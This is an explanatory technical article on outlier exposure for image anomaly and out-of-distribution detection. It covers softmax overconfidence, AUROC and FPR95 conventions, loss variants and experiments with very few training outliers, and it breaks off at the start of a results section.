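# Outlier exposure with few, one or no real outlier images, and text or generated outliers as substitutes

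## What outlier detection is and how it is measured

Outlier detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same kind of data as a given collection of examples, called the normal data. An input that does not is an outlier, also called an anomaly, novelty or out-of-distribution (OOD) example, depending on the field. Outlier exposure is one way to build a detector. Engineers train it on normal data together with examples of what it should reject, hoping that it will also reject kinds of input it has never seen. The name comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which took its training outliers from very large, existing collections of images and text. Not every application has such a collection, which raises the question of how few real outliers are enough and whether class names, sentences or generated images can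 replace them.

The need for detection comes from the way classifiers work. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, and for every input it computes one raw number, a logit, per class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a photograph of a teapot given to a classifier of dogs still comes out as some breed of dog. It may come out with a high probability, too, because the exponential function magnifies small differences. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 the first class gets 67%; raise the 2 to a 4 and it gets 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed this property for the confident errors they saw. When they fed random noise to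 a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. Two years earlier Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had produced images that no person could recognise and that networks nonetheless labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. They searched for those images deliberately, so their work establishes that such errors exist and not how often they turn up in ordinary use. The gap remains open in practice: Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, point out that leading image classifiers still come without outlier detection as an integral part.

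One remedy is to add a class called "everything else" and train on examples of it, but those examples are hard to collect. For a classifier of garden birds, everything else includes trucks, X-rays, blank frames from a broken camera, birds from another continent and things nobody has yet photographed. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, give this difficulty as the reason researchers traditionally trained anomaly detectors on normal data alone. A classical alternative is to assume that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs and train a classifier to separate normal data from uniform noise. With unlimited noise samples, this provably finds the right boundary. But a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no feasible amount of noise covers a space with that many dimensions.

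### One normal class or several

Researchers study the problem in two settings, and a method for one does not always carry over to the other.

In anomaly detection, the normal data form one undivided class. The detector might be trained on a few thousand photographs of intact screws, and its only task is to determine whether a new photograph belongs with them. In out-of-distribution detection, the normal data come in several labelled classes, and the system must both assign normal inputs to their classes and flag inputs that belong to none. The labels help with detection because uncertainty between classes is a sign that an input may belong to none of them. Liznerski and colleagues note that discarding the labels turns the second setting into the first. However, a score based on uncertainty between classes is meaningless in anomaly detection because there is only one class.

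*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reserves "anomaly detection" for cases where a few unnoticed anomalies may contaminate the training data, and "novelty detection" for cases where the training data are clean. It also describes "open-set recognition", which is closely related to out-of-distribution detection. In this task, a classifier learns some of the classes in a dataset and is then tested on all of them. The survey acknowledges that authors use these names interchangeably.

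The usual test for anomaly detection is the one-versus-rest test, which reuses an ordinary classification dataset. For example, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and cat. The experimenter treats one class, such as airplane, as normal and trains a detector on its training images, with or without training outliers from elsewhere. The experimenter then tests the detector on new airplane images and on images from the other nine classes, which all count as outliers. The experimenter repeats this with each class as the normal one and averages the results. Any training outliers must not come from the nine classes used as test outliers, because the test would then measure recognition of known kinds of outlier instead of detection of new ones.

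Leave-one-class-out reverses these roles, so the other nine classes together are normal and the airplanes are the outliers. The normal data now fall into several separate clusters, and the detector has to accept birds, trucks and ships while rejecting airplanes, which have something in common with all three. Liznerski and colleagues call this version more challenging and "perhaps less typical". How typical it is depends on the application. A camera over a production line records one kind of object, while a filter for uploaded photographs has to accept thousands.

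To test out-of-distribution detection, experimenters usually treat a whole dataset as normal and take the outliers from other datasets. But datasets differ in sharpness, cropping and colour as well as in content. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that standardised many of these tests, reports the criticism that a method could do well on early benchmarks by detecting these superficial differences.

### Scores, AUROC and FPR95

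Almost every detector works by computing an outlier score, a single number that should be higher the less an input resembles the normal data. A threshold turns the score into a decision: reject whatever lies above it, accept the rest. (Some authors score normality instead, so that high means normal. This flips the sign and changes nothing else.)

The simplest score needs no new training. It is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced: take the probability that the classifier gives to its favourite class, and put a minus sign in front,

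$$s(x) = -\max_c \, p_c(x).$$

This is consistent with the 91% on random noise. A detector can work even when all the probabilities are far too high, as long as those for outliers are usually lower than those for normal inputs.

That suggests measuring the order directly, and this is what AUROC does. Suppose a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, but on no pickup trucks and no house numbers, receives five images (the figures are invented):

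| Image | Status | Highest softmax probability | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | normal | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Horse | normal | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Pickup truck | outlier | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Cat | normal | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| House number | outlier | 0.35 | −0.35 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen normal example. Two outliers and three normal images make six pairs. The house number scores above all three normal images, which gives three correct pairs. The pickup truck scores above the ship and the horse but below the cat, which gives two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83.3%. A tie counts as half a correct pair. A detector that scores every outlier above every normal example gets 100%, and one that assigns scores at random gets 50% on average.

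AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal images wrongly rejected as the threshold falls from the top of the scale. The house number comes first, so half the outliers are caught without rejecting any normal images. The cat comes next, a false alarm on one third of the normal images, and then the pickup truck, at which point all the outliers are caught. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, the same number as before. Some authors, including Liznerski and colleagues, write AUC for the same quantity.

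AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect two things that matter to a user: how far apart the scores of normal inputs and outliers are, and how rare outliers are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) constructs imaginary detectors with identical AUROC, some with a wide gap between the two groups of scores and others with so small a gap that a slightly misplaced threshold would make them perform badly. If one input in a thousand is an outlier and a detector wrongly rejects 5% of normal inputs, its user sees about fifty false alarms for every real outlier, even if the detector's AUROC is high.

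The second common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of the positive class, and FPR95 is the share of the other class that it wrongly labels as positive at that threshold. Lower is better. However, authors disagree about which class is positive.

Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal data wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of outliers. Most later papers count normal data as positive, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already done. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal data. The two definitions give different values for the same detector on the five images above. With so few images, 95%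 of a class means all of it. A threshold low enough to catch both outliers, including the pickup truck, also flags the cat, which is one of the three normal images, so FPR95 is 33%. A threshold high enough to accept all three normal images also accepts the pickup truck, which is one of the two outliers, so FPR95 is 50%.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) points out that the FPR95 in the outlier exposure paper is a false negative rate under the other convention. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) proposes separate names for the two versions and finds that papers that cite one another switch between them without saying so. An FPR95 from Hendrycks and colleagues therefore can't be compared directly with one from a recent benchmark. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change which pairs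 are ranked correctly.

The choice of positive class also affects how the threshold is set. If normal data are the positive class, the threshold depends only on the normal data and stays the same for every set of test outliers, whereas it changes with each set if outliers are the positive class. A detector in use has only one threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold without using the test outliers and keeping it the same for all of them.

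### Near and far outliers, and the image sets

The difficulty of a test depends mostly on how much the outliers resemble the normal data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) explain the usual terms, "near" and "far" outliers, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include mammals, flowers and vehicles. For this classifier, images of house numbers are far outliers. CIFAR-10 images are near outliers because they show other animals and vehicles in the same style and at the same size.

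A handful of image sets recur throughout this research:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten and a hundred classes; no class appears in both, though some are close, such as "truck" in the first and "pickup truck" in the second.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in about 22,000 classes, of which the standard version, ImageNet-1k, uses a thousand.
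- ImageNet-30 is a subset of thirty ImageNet classes that researchers use for one-versus-rest tests.
- SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit.
- Textures, also called DTD, has 47 classes of surface pattern such as "cracked" and "braided", and serves both as a source of far outliers and as a one-versus-rest test of its own.
- MVTec-AD consists of photographs from manufacturing, where the normal images show intact objects and the outliers show the same objects with defects.

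Whether an outlier dataset is "near" or "far" depends on the normal dataset it is compared with. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) groups test sets by measured distance from the normal data. It places SVHN in a middle group when CIFAR-10 is normal, but in the far group when the normal data are Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The distinction is even less clear for ImageNet-1k. Its classes cover so much that, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the usual split is based on how difficult the outliers are to detect rather than strictly on what they show. The greater difficulty of near outliers on such a split is therefore a result of how the groups were chosen.

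Label errors blur the boundary between normal data and outliers. In a recent project to relabel the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, 2,597 images received none of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these one by one and confirmed that 655 show something outside the thousand classes, while 962 show something that belongs to one of them. Researchers who used the original labels had been counting those 655 outliers as normal.

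### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Several of the substitutes for outlier images are text, so a detector needs a way to compare text with images. This is usually CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. In each training step, the networks process a batch of N pairs, and the training program computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all N × N combinations of an image and a text. The loss rewards matching each image to its own text among the N texts, and each text to its own image among the N images. Training therefore raises the similarity of the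 N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The trained model can compare an image with any text. To classify a photograph, one writes a sentence for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", computes the photograph's similarity to each sentence, multiplies the similarities by a constant, commonly 100, and applies the softmax. The constant is needed because the raw similarities lie close together. If the photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog sentence and 0.25 to the cat sentence, the scaled values differ by 3, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 95%.

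## How outlier exposure trains a detector

Ordinary training places no constraint on how a classifier responds to anything outside the normal data. Outlier exposure adds one, as a second term in the training loss. Hendrycks and colleagues state it in a general form that leaves the details open. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{normal}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big]$$

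Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is a normal example with label $y$, $x'$ is a training outlier, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The first term is the loss the network would have without outlier exposure. The second term is large when the network treats a training outlier like normal data, and λ sets its weight. If the normal data have no labels, $y$ drops out. The engineer picks an outlier loss that suits the detector's score, so that training acts directly on the number used to accept or reject inputs.

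### Fine-tuning a classifier

When the score is the maximum softmax probability, an outlier should get as low a maximum as possible. With $k$ classes the lowest possible value is $1/k$, which occurs when every class has the same probability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $U$ and the network's prediction $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = H(U;p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ln p_c$$

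The procedure starts from a classifier that already works. At each step the training program

1. draws a batch of labelled normal images and a batch of training outliers, which need no labels;
2. computes the ordinary classification loss on the normal images and $H(U;p)$ on the outliers;
3. multiplies the outlier loss by λ, which is 0.5 for images, and adds it to the classification loss;
4. changes all the weights of the network slightly, in the direction that lowers the sum.

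Training lasts ten epochs, or passes through the normal data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the same procedure, with 128 normal images and 256 outliers per step. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this means about 390 steps and 100,000 outliers per epoch, or about a million outliers over ten epochs.

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a training outlier and predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The outlier loss is −(ln 0.90 + 2 ln 0.05)/3, or about 2.03. The loss reaches its minimum of ln 3, about 1.10, when the classifier predicts one third for each class. Almost all of the excess comes from the two small probabilities, because ln 0.05 is about −3.00 while ln 0.90 is about −0.11.

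The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/k$. In the example, this is +0.57 for the first class and −0.28 for each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so the high logit falls and the two low ones rise. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would change the prediction to about 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10 and lower the loss to 1.59. The gradient shrinks as the prediction flattens and is zero when all three probabilities are equal.

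Training changes weights that the network uses for every image, so a change that flattens the prediction for a photograph of a teapot may also flatten the one for a dog. The classification loss on the normal batch penalizes the flatter prediction for the dog. The easiest way to lower both loss terms is to learn features that distinguish teapots from dogs and to lower the confidence only where the teapot features occur.

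Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ without using the test outliers. They tuned it on noise and on damaged copies of normal images, such as images cut into sixteen tiles and reassembled in random order, images with inverted colours, and averages of two images. They also kept λ low enough that the classifier's accuracy barely fell. On CIFAR-10, its error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%.

### The 2018 image results

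For the small images in SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures from the web. They took training outliers from the full ImageNet for Tiny ImageNet and for Places365, a set of 1.8 million scene photographs in 365 categories. To keep the training and test outliers separate, they removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images and every ImageNet-1k image from the full ImageNet. They tested each classifier on eight or nine outlier datasets, including random noise, computer-drawn blobs, textures, house numbers and scenes.

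| Normal data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

All values are percentages, averaged over ten runs and over the test outliers. FPR95 counts outliers as positive.

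The gains vary widely between test sets, and much of the average gain comes from outliers that few applications will encounter. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, three of the eight test sets are noise or blobs. Outlier exposure lowers the average FPR95 from 50% to 14% on these three, but only from 70% to 53% on the five sets of real photographs. It does almost nothing on CIFAR-10, the most similar of the five, where FPR95 goes from 64.9% to 62.1% and AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%. The Places365 classifier does no better against photographs from 69 other scene categories, with an FPR95 of 87.3% before and 87.5% after. Outlier exposure does sometimes help with near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, it lowers FPR95 from 43.5% to 28.0%.

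The separation of training from test outliers in the CIFAR experiments was also limited, because it removed individual images rather than kinds of image. A collection of 80 million web pictures very probably contains bedrooms, walls and house fronts much like those in the test sets. The experiments therefore measure detection of new datasets, but the network may have been trained on images similar to some of those in them.

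Two changes improve these numbers. One is to score test images with $-H(U;p)$, the quantity used in the training loss, instead of the maximum probability. On the same fine-tuned networks, this lowers FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The other is to include the outliers from the start of training. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached an FPR95 of 6.2%, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning, and its classification error fell to 4.26%, below that of the network trained without outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues still fine-tuned in their main experiments because training from scratch takes longer and can need more memory.

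### Other forms of the loss

The most obvious alternative to training for a uniform prediction is to add a reject class, a class for "everything else" with the training outliers as its examples. This is harder to learn than a uniform prediction, because the network must treat images as different as teapots and X-rays as one category. Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive than the ordinary classifier, even with outlier exposure. It fits better when the engineer knows what the outliers will be. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, adds a reject class to a classifier and treats the result as a rough upper bound on performance when the kind of outlier is known and labelled in advance.

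Liu and colleagues replace the probabilities with the energy of an input, which they compute from the logits:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Energy keeps information that the softmax discards. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues show a photograph from CIFAR-10 and a house number to which the same classifier gives maximum probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. The outlier loss then demands a gap between two fixed levels, $m_{\text{in}}$ for normal data and $m_{\text{out}}$ for outliers:

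$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

For CIFAR-10 the best levels were −23 for normal images and −5 for outliers. The house number above is 2.11 below its level, which adds a penalty of about 4.5. The normal photograph is 11.81 above its level, which adds about 139, so most of the early penalty comes from normal images. An image that has passed its level adds no penalty, whereas the cross-entropy keeps changing the prediction until it is exactly uniform.

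With the same training outliers, this loss lowered FPR95 from 8.5% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues count normal data as positive and use six test sets without noise, so their figures for outlier exposure differ from those of 2018. Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the house-number test set, where FPR95 fell from 66% to 29%. On the other five test sets, the average fell from 56.5% to 51.3%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network with only one random seed, so the smaller differences are less certain.

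Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the uniform target but measure distance from it differently. Their outlier loss is the sum of the absolute differences $|1/k - p_c|$. For the prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, this sum is 1.13. Half of it comes from the one large probability, which contributes almost nothing to the cross-entropy. They also add a term on the normal data that penalises the squared difference between the network's average confidence and its accuracy on the training set, so a network that gets 95% of its training images right is pushed towards an average confidence of about 95%.

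Their FPR95, which counts outliers as positive, is 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.5% and 38.5% for the original loss. However, the network's accuracy on normal images from CIFAR-100 falls from 75.7% to 73.1%. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe this drop as insignificant, but it might matter to an engineer who needs the classifier for its original purpose. Without the confidence term, accuracy falls further, to 71.3%.

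None of these losses suits a density model, a network that has no classes and assigns each image a probability of occurring. Such a model looks like a natural outlier detector, but it can fail badly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave house numbers a higher probability than the photographs it was trained to model. Its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. They fine-tuned it with a margin loss on pairs of one normal image and one outlier:

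$$\max\big(0,\; n + \text{nll}(x) - \text{nll}(x')\big)$$

where nll is the negative logarithm of the probability and $n$ is the number of pixels. The loss reaches zero only when the outlier's nll exceeds that of the normal image by at least one unit per pixel. Two epochs of this raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8%, and the average over eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%. At a strict threshold the repair is less impressive: to catch 95% of the house numbers, the model still flags 87% of normal images.

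The margin loss needs no class labels, so it also works in anomaly detection, but a binary classifier (BCE) and the hypersphere classifier (HSC) are more common there. BCE learns to separate normal data from training outliers. HSC learns to map normal data near one point and outliers away from it.

### Outlier exposure in current research

The 2018 figures come from small networks, most of which were trained only on the dataset in question, and they don't indicate how well current detectors perform. The loss is still in use. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates it with the same two terms and also describes MixOE, a variant that blends a normal image with a training outlier to obtain examples between the two. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists other extensions that select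 the most useful outliers from a collection or use real outliers to make more informative ones.

Some recent work questions the uniform target. Under the original loss, a classifier of dogs and trucks trained with a wolf as an outlier must learn that the wolf resembles a truck as much as a dog. *AOE* (2026) argues that this squeezes the margins between classes too far and so limits how well outliers separate from normal data. It derives a softer target from the network's own logits for the outlier, using a temperature that is learned during training and not used afterwards. According to the paper, the benefit depends on outliers that are somewhat related to the normal classes, as the wolf is. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most work on outlier exposure for dealing only with the network's outputs. Its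 method learns separate subspaces for the internal features of normal data and of outliers, and scores a new input by how much better one subspace reconstructs it than the other.

A more basic objection is to the outliers themselves. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that training can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier it has seen, and *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions needed to detect near outliers. Both propose doing without real outliers. Sometimes this is unavoidable. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a factory that listens for defects in its machines. Healthy machines are easy to record, but defects are rare, so a diverse collection of their sounds is hard to obtain.

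### Why the detector catches new kinds of outlier

Outlier exposure works on datasets the network was not trained on, which is all the more surprising given the worry about bias. Part of the explanation predates the method. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) asked what a binary classifier learns when one class is the normal data and the other is samples from a reference distribution, such as uniform noise.

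Let $h(x)$ be the density of the normal data at the point $x$ relative to the reference, so that $h(x)=4$ means that $x$ is four times as likely under the normal data as under the reference. If the training set holds ρ reference examples for every normal one, then the share of normal examples among all those at $x$ is

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

The best possible classifier accepts $x$ when this share exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $h(x)>\rho$. The region it accepts is therefore a density level set, the set of all inputs where the relative density of normal data exceeds a fixed level. Steinwart and colleagues proved that a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest achievable value if and only if the region it accepts approaches this set. They also proved that the region accepted by a support vector machine, a classical type of classifier, approaches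 this set as the number of samples grows.

The samples from the reference therefore need not resemble the outliers that appear later. The classifier uses the reference samples to measure how common normal data are at each point, and it rejects a new kind of input because normal data are rare there compared with the reference.

The classifier version of outlier exposure has no output for "normal", but the same ratio governs it. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, the prediction that minimises the loss at each point can be worked out exactly:

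$$f_c(x)=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\lambda}\,p(c\mid x)+\frac{\lambda}{h(x)+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of class $c$ given that $x$ is normal, and $h$ now compares the normal data with the training outliers. The prediction is a blend of the correct class probabilities and the uniform distribution, and λ replaces ρ. Suppose there are three classes, λ = 0.5, and an image could belong to only one class if it is normal. If the image is twenty times as likely under the normal data as under the training outliers, its maximum probability is 0.98. If it is one-twentieth as likely, its maximum probability is 0.39, close to the lowest possible value of one third.

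The formula also suggests why a few normal images among the training outliers do little harm. If 1% of the images in a web collection show cats and the normal data are similar cat images, then $h$ for a typical cat image is about 100, and the detector's prediction for it barely changes.

In principle, any reference that covers the whole space will work, including uniform noise, but whether noise works in practice depends on the number of dimensions. Steinwart and colleagues tested their method on ten-dimensional data and on twelve-dimensional measurements of one computer's network traffic. Cutting each of ten dimensions in half gives 1,024 cells, so their 2,000 noise samples put about two in each. Cutting each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image in half gives 2<sup>3072</sup> cells, a number with 925 digits, and eighty million noise images would leave practically all of them empty.

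Uniform noise makes poor training outliers. Its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, while those in photographs are mostly similar, so a classifier can separate airplanes from noise perfectly by measuring smoothness. It then accepts cats and trucks as well, because photographs of them are just as smooth, and no noise image is similar enough to a photograph to correct the mistake. Photographs from the web are also smooth, so the network has to learn something about airplanes to tell them apart.

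Changing the reference also changes which images the detector should flag, since, as Steinwart and colleagues emphasise, the reference and level together define an anomaly. With web photographs as the reference, an outlier is an image more typical of the web than of the normal data, which is close to what most users want.

But the theorem does not explain the results on natural images. Eighty million photographs fill no more cells of pixel space than eighty million noise images do, so coverage of pixel space cannot be why the photographs work. They may cover the space of features that a network computes, such as edges, fur and wheels, but this is a conjecture and not part of the theorem.

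The theorem also doesn't determine how a detector behaves in regions where the reference has no samples. Under the theorem, a detector for house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could respond to emojis in any way, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that its FPR95 on a set of icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The Tiny ImageNet detector, however, still flagged 45% of normal images after outlier exposure in order to catch 95% of random noise. On near outliers, training can help less than the theorem predicts. A CIFAR-100 detector with unlimited data would learn to reject cars and airplanes, which are common in a large web collection, but the actual detector hardly improved on them. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited samples and doesn't specify how many outliers a real network needs.

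## How many outlier images are needed, down to one

Hendrycks and colleagues had 80 million web images available, but their short fine-tuning runs often used only about 1% of them, and cutting the collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference to detection. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tried far smaller numbers and found that 64 random photographs were enough to beat the best earlier result on one benchmark. A year later, Liznerski and colleagues, largely the same team, repeated the comparison against a stronger competing method and added a search for the best and worst single image. Both papers study anomaly detection with networks trained from random weights, which have learned nothing from other images beforehand.

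### The two losses

With only one normal class there are no class probabilities to flatten, so the detector needs a different output. A network φ turns an image $x$ into a vector φ(x), and a function $l$ turns that vector into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the image is normal. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln l(\phi(x_i))+(1-y_i)\ln\big(1-l(\phi(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

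where $y_i$ is 1 for a normal image and 0 for a training outlier. BCE and HSC both use this loss and differ only in $l$.

BCE is the standard binary classifier. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$l(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

It accepts every vector on one side of a flat boundary, no matter how far the vector is from those of the normal images.

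HSC uses the distance from the origin instead, with $l(z)=e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2}$. The accepted vectors now fill a ball around the origin, and the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2-(1-y_i)\ln\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}\big)\Big]$$

For a normal image, the loss is its squared distance from the origin. For an outlier, the loss is large near the origin and falls quickly with distance. At a squared distance of 0.1, $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.905, so the network rates the outlier as 90% likely to be normal, and the loss is −ln(0.095), or about 2.35. At a squared distance of 4, the rating is below 2% and the loss is about 0.02. A small increase in squared distance lowers the loss about 500 times as much at 0.1 as at 4. Outliers that still sit among the normal images therefore affect training most, while those already moved away have little effect. The squared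 distance is also the outlier score of a test image.

The experiments used $\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2+1}-1$ instead of the squared distance. It grows more slowly, so images far from the origin have less influence on training. The outlier at squared distance 4 then still has a loss of 0.34. With this change and random crops and colour shifts of the training images, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 96.1%, compared with 94.5% for the plain squared distance.

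Without outliers, only the first term of the HSC loss remains. This is the loss of Deep SVDD, an older method that trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed centre. A network could reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image to the centre, but then it couldn't distinguish outliers from normal images. A single training outlier rules this out, because the loss for an outlier at the centre is infinite.

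### Why a plain classifier should fail on few outliers

Suppose each image is a point on a sheet of paper, with the normal images clustered in the middle. If the training outliers surround the cluster, a flexible classifier learns a closed boundary around it and works well. If they all lie to the right, the classifier can separate the two groups with a vertical line. It then accepts everything to the left of the line, including points at the far left edge that resemble nothing it was trained on. HSC is still trained to keep its accepted region small, so it should reject those points too.

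Liznerski and colleagues call the one-sided case skewed and say it arises when there are too few outliers to cover the space, when the space has too many dimensions, or when the outliers cluster together. A few dozen photographs in a space of thousands of dimensions are an extreme case. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues describes the limit of unlimited samples, so it guarantees nothing for a sample this small. By this reasoning, BCE should need enormous numbers of outliers, and HSC should outperform it whenever outliers are scarce.

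### Results with all available outliers

The team first used as many outliers as training could take. For each normal class of CIFAR-10, they trained a small network with three convolutional layers for 200 passes over the 5,000 normal images. Each batch held 128 normal images and 128 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, so training used about a million outliers without repeating any. For ImageNet-30, they used a larger network and took outliers from ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet, after excluding the thousand standard classes.

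| Normal data | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Best method without outliers | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet-30 | 61.1 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 59.0 | – | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Textures | 56.8 | – | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 86.3 | – | 87.3 | 86.4 |

All values are AUROC in percent on one-versus-rest tests, averaged over the normal classes. A dash means there was no published result to compare with.

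CSI was the best method without outliers on the first two benchmarks. It trains a network on distorted copies of the normal images. The network learns to place mild distortions of an image close together and strong ones apart, and to recognise which distortion it received. BCE does none of this but scores higher on average. On airplanes BCE reaches 96.4% and CSI 89.9%, while CSI is slightly better on automobiles and horses.

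BCE and HSC hardly differ when outliers are plentiful. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 0.2 percentage points, and repeated runs on a single class vary by about as much. On Fashion-MNIST, outliers barely help, since Deep SVDD gets 86.3% without them.

An earlier paper reported that a similar binary classifier scored only 56.1% on ImageNet-30, close to chance. It was trained with the focal loss, a version of binary cross-entropy that gives more weight to badly classified examples. Ruff and colleagues' own version of the focal loss reached 97.5%. They could not inspect the earlier code, but they suggest that unbalanced batches may partly explain the gap. Balancing batches matters even more when outliers are scarce. If a training program draws at random from 5,000 normal images and one outlier, most batches contain no outlier. With balanced batches, half the images in every batch are outliers, even if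 they are all copies of one photograph.

### From a million outliers to a handful

The team then trained BCE and HSC with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on outlier images, up to the full set. When there were fewer than 128, they filled the batch by repeating images. Random cropping, flipping, colour changes and added noise made the copies differ somewhat, even when there was only one original image.

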